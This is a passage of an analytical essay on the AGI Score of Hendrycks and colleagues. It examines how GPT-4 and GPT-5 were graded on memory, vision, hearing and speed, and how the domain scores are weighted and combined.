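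Good results on familiar problems shouldn't count for much in this domain, which is supposed to measure how a system handles unfamiliar ones. The survey *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 beat ChatGPT on standard logic tests, but that both struggled when the questions differed from the familiar kind.

Even so, a model can struggle with unfamiliar problems and still have some ability to reason. GPT-4 might well have earned a point or two under a rule like the one for mathematics, which would have made the increase to GPT-5's seven points look smaller.

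## Scoring memory, and the ban on outside tools

GPT-5 earned 27 of the 30 points for language, mathematics and reasoning, but only 8 of the 30 points for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues divide the memory points among working memory, long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval. Repeating a phone number right after hearing it takes working memory, still knowing the number two days later takes storage, and listing words that rhyme with "tone" takes retrieval.

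| Domain | Part | Points available | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Working memory | Text | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| | Sound | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| | Images and video | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| | Combinations of these | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Storage | Associative memory | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| | Meaningful memory | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| | Verbatim memory | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | Fluency | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| | Avoiding hallucination | 4 | 0 | 0 |
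| Total | | 30 | 6 | 8 |

GPT-5's two extra points come from parts that involve images, which GPT-4 couldn't process. The difference between GPT-5's two published totals, 58% and 57%, also seems to come from working memory. In the version with the higher total, the summary table lists five points for this domain, but the scores for its parts add up to four.

### Working memory

The text tests are very short. A model might have to add 40 to the list 10, 20, 30 and then reverse it, or read "Fleep, Zorp, Glim, Chair" and put only the nonsense words in alphabetical order, leaving out "Chair". Recalling a sequence earns one point and transforming it earns the other. GPT-4 already had both points, so GPT-5 couldn't score higher, although it can take in far more text at once. Hendrycks and colleagues count that improvement in the long-document point under reading and writing.

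Images and video are worth four points, twice as much as text or sound, because other domains already test some working memory for text and sound. A model can earn one point each for recognising images it saw earlier, editing a picture as instructed, keeping a sense of location, and answering questions about a film of up to three hours. Some of the film questions are trick questions, such as one asking for the midi-chlorian count that Ben Kenobi gives for Darth Vader in *Star Wars*, when the film never mentions midi-chlorians.

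Hendrycks and colleagues don't say which of these four points GPT-5 earned. It almost certainly wasn't the location point, which requires a score above 90% on MindCube Tiny, a version of a benchmark that tests whether a model can imagine a space from a few views of it. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report that GPT-5 scored 59.7% on MindCube, up from 38.8% for GPT-4o. Khoja also co-authored the AGI paper, and Hendrycks contributed to the article.

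To test memory for sound, the grader might play two sequences of notes and ask whether they are the same, or ask the model to repeat a sentence in a deeper voice and make it sound like a question. GPT-5 earned neither of the two points for sound, but it earned one of the two for combining different kinds of information. One of those is for remembering which picture went with which word. The other is for the dual n-back test, in which the player follows a stream of images and a stream of sounds at once and reports whenever an item matches the one two steps earlier in its stream.

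### How a storage test works

In one storage test, the grader gives the model a new 3,000-word short story with several characters and interlocking plots. The model then goes through 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The grader opens a new session, so that the story is no longer in the model's context window, and turns off outside tools such as internet search. The grader then asks about the main events, conflicts and themes, and why the characters acted as they did. The model doesn't need to remember the exact wording.

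The other tests have the same structure but different material:

- Associative memory: the grader introduces several fictional people, each with a name, age, occupation and hobby, and asks two days later who the botanist is. Other versions pair names with faces or voices.
- Procedures and preferences, which are also part of associative memory: the grader teaches the model a three-step method for cleaning a certain type of dataset. After a week's worth of experiences, the grader supplies such a dataset and tells the model to clean it. The model should also remember a user's wishes without a reminder, such as always using the Oxford comma.
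- Meaningful memory: besides the story, the model has to remember a film and its own past conversations, including whether a user mentioned one subject before or after another.
- Verbatim memory: the model has to reproduce a phone number, a limerick, a short mathematical proof or a circuit diagram.

One test of preferences checks whether a model replaces old information with new. A user mentions that they now weigh 160 pounds rather than 155, and a week later asks the model for their body mass index. A model that has stored the correction will use 160.

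In another test, the model sees 10 to 20 words and has to list them 48 hours later. It must name at least 90% of them, and at least 90% of the words it names must be correct. With 20 words, it could forget two and add two wrong ones and still pass. Hendrycks and colleagues give no human results for this test. Few people could recall 18 of 20 words two days after seeing them once, so the test seems to demand more than a typical educated adult can do.

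It is also unclear what 48 hours means for a chatbot. A model that nobody uses for two days has no experiences from that time to remember or confuse with the story. Hendrycks and colleagues write "48 hours' worth of experiences" in most of the tests and "48 hours (equivalent)" for the film, so they probably mean an amount of activity rather than elapsed time, but they don't say how many words or conversations that would be.

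This matters less than it might, because the new session is the main safeguard against a model passing by using working memory. Within a single session, a model with a large enough context window could do so by keeping the story and everything that followed in context. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore require a new session for every test in the domain.

### Why both models scored zero on storage

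During training, developers adjust a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. After release, the weights normally stay the same. If a user tells the model a story, the model can use it while it remains in the context window, but reading it doesn't change the weights. When the next session begins with an empty context window, the model has no trace of the story.

Khoja and Hiscott say current models are "frozen" after training and reset with every new session. According to *‘It’s missing something’* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said when GPT-5 came out that it still lacked important things, including the ability to "continuously learn" after launch.

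Given the test conditions, both models' score of zero on memory storage follows almost entirely from how they work. GPT-5's much better reading and reasoning couldn't have helped it answer questions about a story it no longer had access to. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report results for individual storage tests.

### Fluency and hallucination

Retrieval is the only one of the three domains in which models score mainly for what they learned in training. Models earn its six fluency points by performing at least as well as a typical well-educated adult, usually within 60 seconds. The grader considers how many answers the model gives and how original they are.

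| Kind of fluency | Example |
|---|---|
| Ideas | List uses for a pencil |
| Expression | Find different ways to say that someone is very successful |
| Solutions | List ways to get a reluctant child to go to school |
| Words | List words that rhyme with "tone" |
| Naming | Name each object in a slideshow as it appears |
| Drawing | Draw different designs by connecting dots with four straight lines |

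GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned four of the six points, presumably the first four, which a model can earn in text. GPT-4 couldn't see a slideshow or draw, and naming also requires real-time video or a view of a computer screen.

The naming test takes its pass mark from the Stroop task, in which people take longer to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" appears in blue than when the word and colour match. A model passes if its extra time is less than 90 milliseconds. Psychologists use this delay to study interference between reading and naming, but a program could have a small delay simply because it takes equally long over everything, so a grader would also have to check its overall speed.

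The other four retrieval points are for not making things up. One example asks for the key strategy behind Napoleon's victory in his South African campaign. Napoleon never fought there, so the model should reject the question. Another asks for Hendrycks's birthday and tells the model to answer only if it knows.

To pass, a model must have a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA without using search or other tools. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, each with a single indisputable answer. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An ideal model would answer as many questions correctly as possible and decline those it wasn't confident about. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving information from a model's context into its weights, uses the same three grades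 and counts vague answers as not attempted.

Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions, over six times the limit. They add that Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated much less often and came close to human rates. This suggests that GPT-5's failure wasn't inevitable for a language model, unlike its failure on storage.

GPT-4's zero is harder to interpret because Wei and colleagues designed SimpleQA's questions to be difficult for GPT-4. Its error rate on them would probably overstate how often it made things up in ordinary use.

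"Hallucination rate" can also mean wrong answers as a share of all questions or as a share of the questions attempted. A model that attempts 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 40 wrong has a rate of 4% on the first measure, which would pass, and 40% on the second, which would fail badly. Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify which they mean. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* adds to the uncertainty by describing SimpleQA as a measure of accuracy "for attempted answers".

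On the first measure, a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues don't set a minimum number of correct answers, but a grader could still withhold the four points, since reaching the pass mark is required for them but doesn't guarantee them. GPT-5 fails on either measure, because if more than 30% of all its answers were wrong, the share among the questions it attempted must have been at least as high.

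The choice of questions also has a large effect. OpenAI tested seven models, including four versions of GPT-5, on other sets of factual tasks with web browsing turned off. Six of the seven had hallucination rates below 5% on LongFact-Concepts, but only two did on FActScore. These tests use longer answers, so the rates aren't directly comparable with those on SimpleQA. A grader who switched tests, as the proposal allows, might have to change the 5% limit too.

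### The argument about capability contortions

A company can give its model a large context window or connect it to a search engine, and users may then hardly notice that it has poor long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a capability contortion: using a strong ability, or an outside tool, to cover for a weak ability. Their argument against counting such workarounds has roughly these steps:

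1. To have general intelligence, a system needs the separate mental abilities that people have, and completing tasks that usually call for them is not enough.
2. Current AI systems are very strong in some of these abilities and very weak in others.
3. A strong ability or an outside tool can often produce the result that the weak ability would have produced.
4. These substitutes are less efficient or less reliable than the missing ability, and they fail on longer or more demanding tasks.
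5. A tester who gives credit for the substitutes will therefore think the system is more general than it is, and may expect AGI too soon.

The first example is using long context windows in place of storage, as when a programmer pastes an entire codebase into every conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is inefficient and expensive, and that too much material can overload the model's attention. They don't expect it to work for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. *Continual Learning*, a blog post about the proposal, adds that information disappears once the context overflows, and gives the example of a household robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week.

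The second example is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents or the web and adds relevant passages to the model's context. A model that would have invented a date can then copy the right one. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that RAG hides two weaknesses. The model still can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no lasting memory that it updates from its experiences. They accept that RAG can search private documents but regard it as looking up facts in a database.

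The fourth step is a claim about the technology, so it could stop being true. If a future model could efficiently and accurately search a record of everything it had ever seen, the objection about efficiency and scale would be much weaker. The argument would then depend on the first step. That step follows naturally from a definition based on human abilities, but anyone who mainly wants to know what an AI system can get done has little reason to accept it.

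Hendrycks and colleagues do suggest something that would count as memory, a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights to take in new experiences, such as a LoRA adapter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights alone and adds a small set of trainable ones. If one part of a model is a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, *W*, LoRA adds the product of two much smaller tables, *B* (1,000 by 8) and *A* (8 by 1,000), so the model uses *W* + *BA*. Training changes only the 16,000 numbers in *B* and *A*, instead of the million in *W*.

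To use this as long-term memory, the software would have to keep training *B* and *A* after the model's release. In the storage test, training on the short story would change some of these numbers. When the grader opened a new session, the context would be empty, but the changes would remain, so the model could answer without looking anything up. Khoja and Hiscott also suggest lasting changes to the weights, and say that storage is the only gap that needs a breakthrough rather than ordinary engineering.

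An adapter is an addition to the original model, like a search engine or a file of notes. Hendrycks and colleagues offer it only as one form that memory might take, and they don't explain whether memory outside the weights could ever qualify.

### What counts as part of the system

To apply the ban on contortions consistently, a grader has to know where the AI system ends and outside help begins. Hendrycks and colleagues give separate instructions for some of the tests:

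| Part of the score | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Commonsense | Tools disabled |
| Arithmetic | Tools disabled |
| Working memory for text | Tools disabled |
| Long-term memory storage | Tools disabled, new session required |
| Hallucination | Tools disabled |
| Current affairs | Search enabled |
| Moving a pointer | Virtual mouse allowed |

The paper doesn't mention tools for most other parts, including calculus and probability. A grader would have to guess whether calculators are forbidden there too, and could reasonably guess that they are.

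Search for current affairs is the clearest exception to the ban. A model that looks up a recent event is using a tool to compensate for missing storage, which exactly fits the definition of a contortion. Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain why they allow it. The exception affects only one point of the score, but it shows that they don't treat all uses of tools to replace missing abilities the same way.

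Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering and can refer back to them, is a harder case. The model seems to be using its strength in writing to compensate for weaker reasoning or working memory. This can make a very large difference, as it did in the card-sorting experiments by Hao and colleagues.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, where it could use chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, a router sends each request to a fast model or a slower "thinking" model, depending on factors such as the request's complexity and whether it needs tools. The system that Hendrycks and colleagues call GPT-5 is therefore already a combination of several models and a program that chooses between them.

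The paper doesn't discuss whether chain of thought is a contortion, though in the speed domain unnecessary thinking time counts against the model. One could defend treating chain of thought differently from search on the grounds that the model writes all of its own reasoning, whereas a search engine brings in information from elsewhere, and that people also work through problems in words.

But that defence would also allow a model to save notes about the short story in a file and reread them in the next session, because the notes would contain only what the model itself had read and written. Hendrycks and colleagues probably want to exclude such notes. To rule them out, a grader would need a different principle, perhaps that lasting memories have to be in the weights. This would fit the suggestion about LoRA, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't adopt it as a rule.

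One objection to the ban is that people rely on notes too. One of the storage examples asks the model to recall a grocery list, which many well-educated adults write down because they don't trust themselves to remember it. Hendrycks and colleagues don't answer this objection directly, but their method suggests a reply. A psychologist testing someone's memory takes the notebook away to isolate memory from other ways of getting the answer. A person without a notebook still remembers a great deal from the day before, while a frozen model without stored notes remembers nothing.

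The reply works better for storage than for the whole score. In the visual domain, Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that people often need tools to produce a complicated image, but they still test AI systems on this ability on the grounds that it is a critical part of general intelligence "in the modern era". Someone could make the same argument for keeping notes.

The most practical objection is that chat products already have memory features. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* lists memory among the functions that AI might be missing, but calls this debatable because "ChatGPT has a form of memory". These features can save facts about a user or search earlier conversations, then add the relevant text to the context of a new session, so the model seems to the user to remember.

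GPT-5 might have passed a few of the storage tests with a feature like this turned on. Saving "always use the Oxford comma" or a phone number as text is easy, and a record of past chats would help with questions about what the user discussed last week. The feature would help much less with recognising a voice, recalling a film or reproducing a diagram. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably classify these features with RAG, which they call no substitute for "holistic, integrated memory". But their instructions for the storage tests name only internet search as an example of an outside tool. They don't say whether ChatGPT's memory was on when they graded GPT-5, or whether they considered it part of the system.

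So the paper gives no general rule for what counts as part of the system, and Hendrycks and colleagues hadn't added one to the project's website by August 2026. GPT-5 missed 22 memory points, and the lack of a rule matters mainly for 14 of them, ten for storage and four for hallucination. The other eight are for working memory and fluency, where the main problem was sound and images. A grader could make the storage result much easier to interpret by running the storage tests with the product's memory feature on and then off, and publishing both scores.

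## Scoring vision, hearing and speed

Vision, hearing and speed account for the remaining 30 points of the AGI Score. GPT-4 received 3 of them, all for speed, and GPT-5 received 13.

| Domain | Part | Points available | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Visual processing | Perception | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| | Generating images and video | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| | Visual reasoning | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| | Spatial scanning | 1 | 0 | 0 |
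| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| | Voice | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| | Phonetic coding | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Rhythm | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Musical judgement | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed | Reading, writing and arithmetic | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | Seven other tests | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 30 | 3 | 13 |

### Vision

Perception has five tasks: recognising what a picture shows, captioning a picture, noticing something odd or missing in a picture, captioning a short video, and noticing something implausible in a video. In the examples, a model has to describe a ferret resting its head on a remote control, notice that an aeroplane has no right wing, and decide whether an animated scene is physically possible.

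A model gets two points if it is proficient at one to four of these tasks and four points if it is proficient at all five. GPT-5's two points could therefore mean that it is proficient at anywhere from one to four tasks, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't publish results for each task. It probably failed at least the video anomaly task, since they use that task to test intuitive physics, which they list among the remaining barriers to AGI.

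The video anomaly task requires more than 85% on IntPhys 2, a benchmark of intuitive physics. Image recognition requires more than 85% on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and 90% on ImageNet-R, which uses drawings, toys and other renditions of familiar objects. Captioning has no stated pass mark, so the grader decides whether a model passes.

For generating images and video, the test gives one point each for ordinary images, complicated images and short videos. The complicated images include a horse with eight legs, an amplifier knob numbered from 1 to 11, and a barefoot Abraham Lincoln touching his toes while George Washington does chin-ups in boots. These are harder to generate than an ordinary image, such as a golden retriever in a park, because the model can't just produce the most typical picture of a horse or a president. GPT-5 received two of the three points, presumably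 for the two kinds of image.

Visual reasoning is worth two points, and a model gets either both or neither. It must score above 80% on each of five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| SPACE | A range of spatial skills |
| SpatialViz-Bench | Mental rotation and folding |
| CharXiv | Questions about charts and figures |
| ERQA | Reasoning about physical actions, such as which path a zip should follow to close a suitcase |
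| ClockBench | Reading the hands of a clock |

One folding question shows a patterned cube from an angle, next to several flat nets, and asks which net can't fold into that cube. It helps to work out which faces would end up opposite each other. When three squares of a net lie in a row, the outer two fold onto opposite sides of the cube. So if the picture shows a star and a circle on neighbouring faces, a net that has them in a row with one square between them can't fold into that cube.

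Clock reading also depends on spatial detail. At 3:40, the hour hand is two-thirds of the way from 3 to 4, so someone who goes by the nearest numeral will answer 4:40. Alek Safar, who published ClockBench in September 2025, described it as a test on which humans do well and language models don't. If GPT-5, released a month earlier, was also bad at reading clocks, it would have lost both points for visual reasoning for that reason alone.

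A model with 95% on four of the benchmarks and 80% on the fifth would average 92% and still score zero. Hendrycks and colleagues don't give human results for any of the five, so it is hard to tell whether 80% is a fair standard for an educated adult. GPT-5's zero shows that it fell short on at least one benchmark, but it could have come close on all five or done very badly on most of them.

The point for spatial scanning is also all or nothing. A model has to trace a path through a maze, count the people in a crowded picture, connect dots, find places on a map and find Waldo, the cartoon character hidden in busy scenes. It also has to say how many fingers are on a hand. These tasks have no numerical pass marks.

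### Hearing

Transcribing speech is worth four of the ten points for hearing, two for clean recordings and two for noisy ones. It is measured by the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. For example, a system that gets seven words wrong, leaves out three and adds one in a 200-word passage makes 11 errors, a rate of 5.5%.

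That would just pass the clean test, where the limit is 5.83%. The limit for noisy speech is 12.69%, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe both figures as human-level. They gave GPT-5 all four points but don't report its error rates. A model can earn full marks without being able to transcribe singing, very strong accents or obscure jargon.

The two limits apply to two parts of LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings from public-domain audiobooks. But the task description for noisy speech mentions pubs, traffic and several people talking, and even a difficult audiobook recording is a poor substitute for those conditions. Passing LibriSpeech is necessary but not sufficient, so a careful grader would also test the model on recordings like the other examples, which include a scene from the film *Goodfellas*.

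Voice is worth three points, two for speech that sounds natural and one for conversation without long delays or too many interruptions. GPT-5 got two. Most likely it sounded natural but failed on conversation, which would fit the complaint by Hendrycks and colleagues that it processes sound and images slowly.

Phonetic coding tests whether a model can hear and manipulate the separate sounds in speech. The grader might ask it to spell a nonsense word, say "glint" without the "l", or decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme. GPT-5 scored zero, even though it transcribes speech as well as people do. A transcriber can use the rest of a sentence to guess an unclear word, but a nonsense word offers no such help.

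GPT-5 also scored zero for rhythm and musical judgement. In the rhythm tasks, the model has to repeat a drum pattern, continue it on the beat, or say whether two patterns are the same. For musical judgement, it has to say which of two notes is higher, which chord clashes more, or what is wrong with the *Alien 3* version of the 20th Century Fox fanfare. None of the questions requires musical vocabulary. GPT-5 earned six of the seven points for transcription and voice and none of the other three.

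### Speed

The speed domain has ten tests, each worth one point. A model earns the point if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult. This is a lower standard than for induction, where full marks require the 90th percentile.

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Searching | Circle a bell in a crowded picture |
| Comparing | Find the mismatched names in two lists |
| Reading | Read a passage for 60 seconds, then explain a term from it |
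| Writing | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds |
| Arithmetic | Multiply 9 × 10 × 11 |
| Simple reaction | Type "g" at each blue flash in a video |
| Choice reaction | Type "L" or "R" to match the direction of an arrow |
| Inspection | Find the one character that differs between two strings |
| Judging an attribute | Say whether 14 and 9 are both even or both odd |
| Moving a pointer | Close browser tabs one at a time |

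Both models received only the points for reading, writing and arithmetic. To test reading speed, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest measuring how long a model takes to begin its answer after receiving 100,000 tokens of text, roughly 150 pages. Someone who reads a page in two minutes would need five hours to read that much. A model that starts answering within a minute is hundreds of times faster, but it gets the same single point as one that only matches the person.

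The original GPT-4 can't have earned its reading point with a text that long. Its standard version could take in 8,192 tokens and a limited-access version 32,768, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*. The graders must have used shorter texts or a later version.

Unnecessary delays count against a model, including "excessive 'thinking' time for simple tasks". A model that reasons for 20 seconds before answering 990 to the multiplication above is slower than an adult who solves it in a few seconds. Hendrycks and colleagues note that GPT-5 often takes a long time in its "thinking" mode.

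Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the seven zeros mainly to images and sound, which GPT-4 couldn't process and GPT-5 processed slowly. This makes sense for tests that involve blue flashes or moving a pointer. It doesn't fully explain the results for comparing and judging an attribute, because every example they give for those two tests is plain text that GPT-4 could read, such as finding the largest of four numbers or deciding which of two words has more vowels. GPT-4 may have answered too slowly or made too many mistakes, but they don't publish its times or answers.

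### Is slowness a trait of the model?

A person's reaction time depends on their eyes, brain and hands, so a psychologist can treat it as a trait of that person. But many of the causes of a chatbot's delay lie outside the model. The request has to travel over the internet, wait for a free computer and pass through any other software in the product. The computer then processes the prompt and generates the answer, including any hidden reasoning.

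A company can change how fast a model responds without changing its weights. It can buy faster hardware, run fewer requests on each machine or turn off the thinking mode. When GPT-4 came out, OpenAI warned that it expected a severe shortage of capacity and limited developers to 40,000 tokens a minute by default. Under that limit, a developer would have needed two and a half minutes to submit 100,000 tokens, however quickly the model could process them.

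A system's design also matters. ChatGPT's first voice feature, described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023), used a chain of separate models. Whisper, a speech recognition system, turned the user's words into text, the chatbot wrote a reply, and a text-to-speech model read it aloud. In 2024, GPT-4o handled text, images and sound in a single network. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports an average response time to speech of 320 milliseconds and a minimum of 232, which it describes as similar to human response times in conversation.

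GPT-4o, released a year before GPT-5, responded to sound in an average of 320 milliseconds, so language models in 2025 didn't have to be slow to respond to sound. That average might still be too slow to pass the reaction tests, since people can respond to a flash in about a quarter of a second.

Some of the delay comes from the model itself. A larger model needs more computation for each word, and some models need to reason at length to get an answer right. Turning off GPT-5's thinking mode would make it faster but could also make it less accurate. In the card-sorting experiments by Hao and colleagues, the older models were less accurate when they answered directly.

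This trade-off is a good reason to count thinking time, since a system shouldn't get credit for careful reasoning on one test and instant answers on another if it can't do both at once. But a speed score also depends on the equipment running the model and the day of the test. If OpenAI moved GPT-5 to faster computers, its AGI Score could rise without any change to the model. Graders could make the score more informative by publishing response times with thinking on and off, along with the date and the service they used.

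### Which GPT-4 did the authors score?

Hendrycks and colleagues write that GPT-4 had "no ability to perceive or generate images". But OpenAI described GPT-4 in its March 2023 technical report as a model that accepts both images and text. In one of the report's examples, GPT-4 explains the joke in a picture of a bulky old monitor connector plugged into a smartphone.

The difference comes from how OpenAI released the model. At launch, the public could send GPT-4 only text. In its launch announcement, OpenAI called image input a research preview and said it was preparing the feature with a single partner. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company was still working to make image input faster, according to *Everything you need to know about GPT-4*.

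OpenAI's partner in testing image input was Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people who are blind or have low vision. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes a trial that began in March 2023 with nearly 200 testers and had grown to 16,000 by September, when they were requesting an average of 25,000 image descriptions a day. OpenAI began offering image input to paying ChatGPT users on 25 September. According to the system card, OpenAI trained the version with vision by the same process as GPT-4 and finished in 2022, so the model could interpret images before the public could use it.

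Hendrycks and colleagues label the system only as "GPT-4 (2023)", which could mean either version. Their description fits what the public could use in the spring and summer of that year, but not the model OpenAI had trained or the product customers had by the end of the year.

GPT-4 with vision might well have earned points for perception, since proficiency at one task is enough for two points. *The Dawn of LMMs* (2023), an early study of this version, lists image recognition and captioning among the tasks it could perform. The model would have had much more trouble with visual reasoning. OpenAI's testers found that it sometimes missed text and mathematical symbols and failed to recognise where things were in an image. One user in the Be My Eyes trial reported that it confidently described a menu item that didn't exist.

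OpenAI trained GPT-4 with vision to refuse to identify people in photographs, and in internal tests the model refused more than 98% of the time. Such a refusal is little evidence of whether the model can recognise a face, but the model could still lose a point for it on a question such as "Who is this?", which is among the popular culture examples in general knowledge.

By the end of 2023, ChatGPT had gained most of the inputs and outputs that GPT-4 lacked in the AGI paper. *ChatGPT accepts voice image input output* describes how OpenAI was adding image input, voice and pictures from DALL·E 3, a separate image generator. A grader who scored the whole product might have given it two points for perception, one for simple images, two to four for transcription and two for natural speech. The total for vision and hearing would then be seven to nine points, compared with zero for GPT-4 in the paper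 and ten for GPT-5.

This guess, based only on descriptions of the product, suggests that much of GPT-5's ten-point gain in these domains could come from comparing it with an early, text-only GPT-4. If Whisper and DALL·E 3 don't count as part of GPT-4 because they are separate models, the same rule has to apply to GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether GPT-5 itself transcribed the speech, spoke the replies and drew the pictures that earned it eight of those ten points.

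## Adding the domains into one percentage

The last step in calculating the AGI Score is to add up the points from each domain. GPT-5 has 29 points for knowledge, language and mathematics, 7 for reasoning, 8 for the three memory domains, and 13 for vision, hearing and speed, for a total of 57%. GPT-4 has 18, 0, 6 and 3 points in the same four groups, for a total of 27%.

Since every domain is worth ten points, adding the domain scores gives the same result as converting each score to a percentage of its maximum and taking the average (arithmetic mean). GPT-5's ten percentages range from 0% for memory storage to 100% for mathematics, and their average is 57%.

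Adding the domain scores makes every point interchangeable. If a future model lost three points for speed and gained three for hearing, its total would stay the same. Compensability is the degree to which a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another, and it is complete in a plain sum.

A model can score 100% only with full marks in all ten domains, so at that level a strength in one domain can't make up for a weakness in another. The method of combining the domains therefore doesn't change which systems count as AGI under the October 2025 definition, though it greatly affects what a score of 57% means.

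### Equal weights and what they hide

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally "to prioritize breadth", though they accept that other weights could be reasonable. They chose equal weights, and gave reasoning no extra weight, because they are somewhat agnostic about which abilities matter most in a machine.

Equal weights still involve a judgement about importance, because someone has to decide what counts as one domain. Memory makes up 30% of the score because it has three domains, while reasoning has one. A grader who kept storage and retrieval together, as many CHC lists do, would have nine domains instead of ten.

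The weights are also very unequal within domains. Planning is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer. Transcribing speech is worth four points, as much as deduction and theory of mind combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) mentions the low weight of planning and adaptation as one of the proposal's debatable choices.

The effect of different weights is easy to calculate from the published domain scores:

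| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ten equal domains | 27% | 57% |
| Vision, hearing and speed left out | 34% | 63% |
| Storage and retrieval merged into one domain | 28% | 61% |
| Knowledge, language and mathematics merged into one domain | 19% | 47% |
| Reasoning counted twice | 25% | 58% |
| Memory storage counted twice | 25% | 52% |

Without vision, hearing and speed, GPT-5 has 44 of 70 points (63%) and GPT-4 has 24 (34%). These totals are arguably worth looking at because they avoid the questions of which GPT-4 was graded and how far the speed scores depend on the computers running the model. GPT-5's lead barely changes, from 30 percentage points to 29.

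Merging knowledge, language and mathematics has a bigger effect because these are GPT-5's best domains. Someone could defend the merger by arguing that all three mostly reflect what a model learned from text. CHC theory separates them, but its divisions come from differences between people and may not be right for language models.

A more general test is to let every domain's weight vary between 5% and 15%. GPT-5's score then ranges from 43.5% to 70.5%, and GPT-4's from 15.5% to 38.5%. The limits on the weights are arbitrary, but these ranges suggest that the choice of weights alone makes GPT-5's score uncertain by more than ten points in either direction.

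GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, so no set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. When two models are each stronger in different domains, a lead of two or three points could easily disappear under another reasonable weighting.

### The authors' warning about the total

Hendrycks and colleagues provide the total for convenience but say it "could be misleading". They give the example of a system with an AGI Score of 90%, which has full marks in everything except memory storage, where it scores zero. Because it couldn't retain anything new, it would have a form of "amnesia" that severely limited what it could do.

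They also compare intelligence to an engine, with overall intelligence as its horsepower, and argue that the weakest components ultimately limit the whole. Khoja and Hiscott similarly write that the full system's capability is "arguably only as strong as its weakest link". Yet they also describe GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI, a figure that comes from adding up the domain scores.

These two ideas don't fit together well. If the weakest part limits the whole, a system that scores zero for storage should have a very low overall score, whatever else it can do. A score of 57% is a fair summary if strengths and weaknesses can be added together, but then the engine analogy is wrong, or at least exaggerated. The paper's solution is to publish the cognitive profile alongside the total, which gives readers the information they need but not a way to combine it.

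### Fourati's alternative

Fourati takes the weakest-link idea more seriously and builds it into the formula. He argues that general intelligence requires what he calls "coherent sufficiency", meaning a reasonable level of ability in every essential domain. He therefore replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages called generalized means, which have one adjustable exponent, *p*:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

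Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the domain scores. The formula raises each score to the power *p*, averages the results, and then reverses the first step by raising the average to the power 1/*p*. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At *p* = 0 the formula would require dividing by zero, so the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores, replaces it. At *p* = −1 the result is the harmonic mean, and it approaches the lowest score as *p* approaches minus infinity.

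A system that scores 100% in one domain and 25% in another has an ordinary average of 62.5%. For *p* = 0.5, its score is about 56%, which is the average of the square roots of 100 and 25 (10 and 5), or 7.5, squared. The geometric mean is the square root of 100 × 25, which is 50%, and the harmonic mean is 40%. A system that scores 62.5% in both domains gets 62.5% for every value of *p*, because it has no imbalance to penalise.

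No single exponent is obviously right. Fourati considers the ordinary average too forgiving and the lowest score too insensitive, because the lowest score changes only when the weakest domain improves. He calculates the mean for every exponent from −1 to 1, plots the results as a curve, and divides the area under the curve by the width of that range. This gives the curve's average height, which is still a percentage, and a system with full marks in every domain still gets 100%.

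He applied this to the first version of the AGI paper, in which GPT-5 had 58%:

| Exponent *p* | Example (100% and 25%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 62.5% | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 50% | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Area under the curve | 50% | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 scores a little over three times as high as GPT-4 on this measure, compared with about twice as high on the AGI Score. But GPT-5 is much further from 100% on this measure than on the AGI Score.

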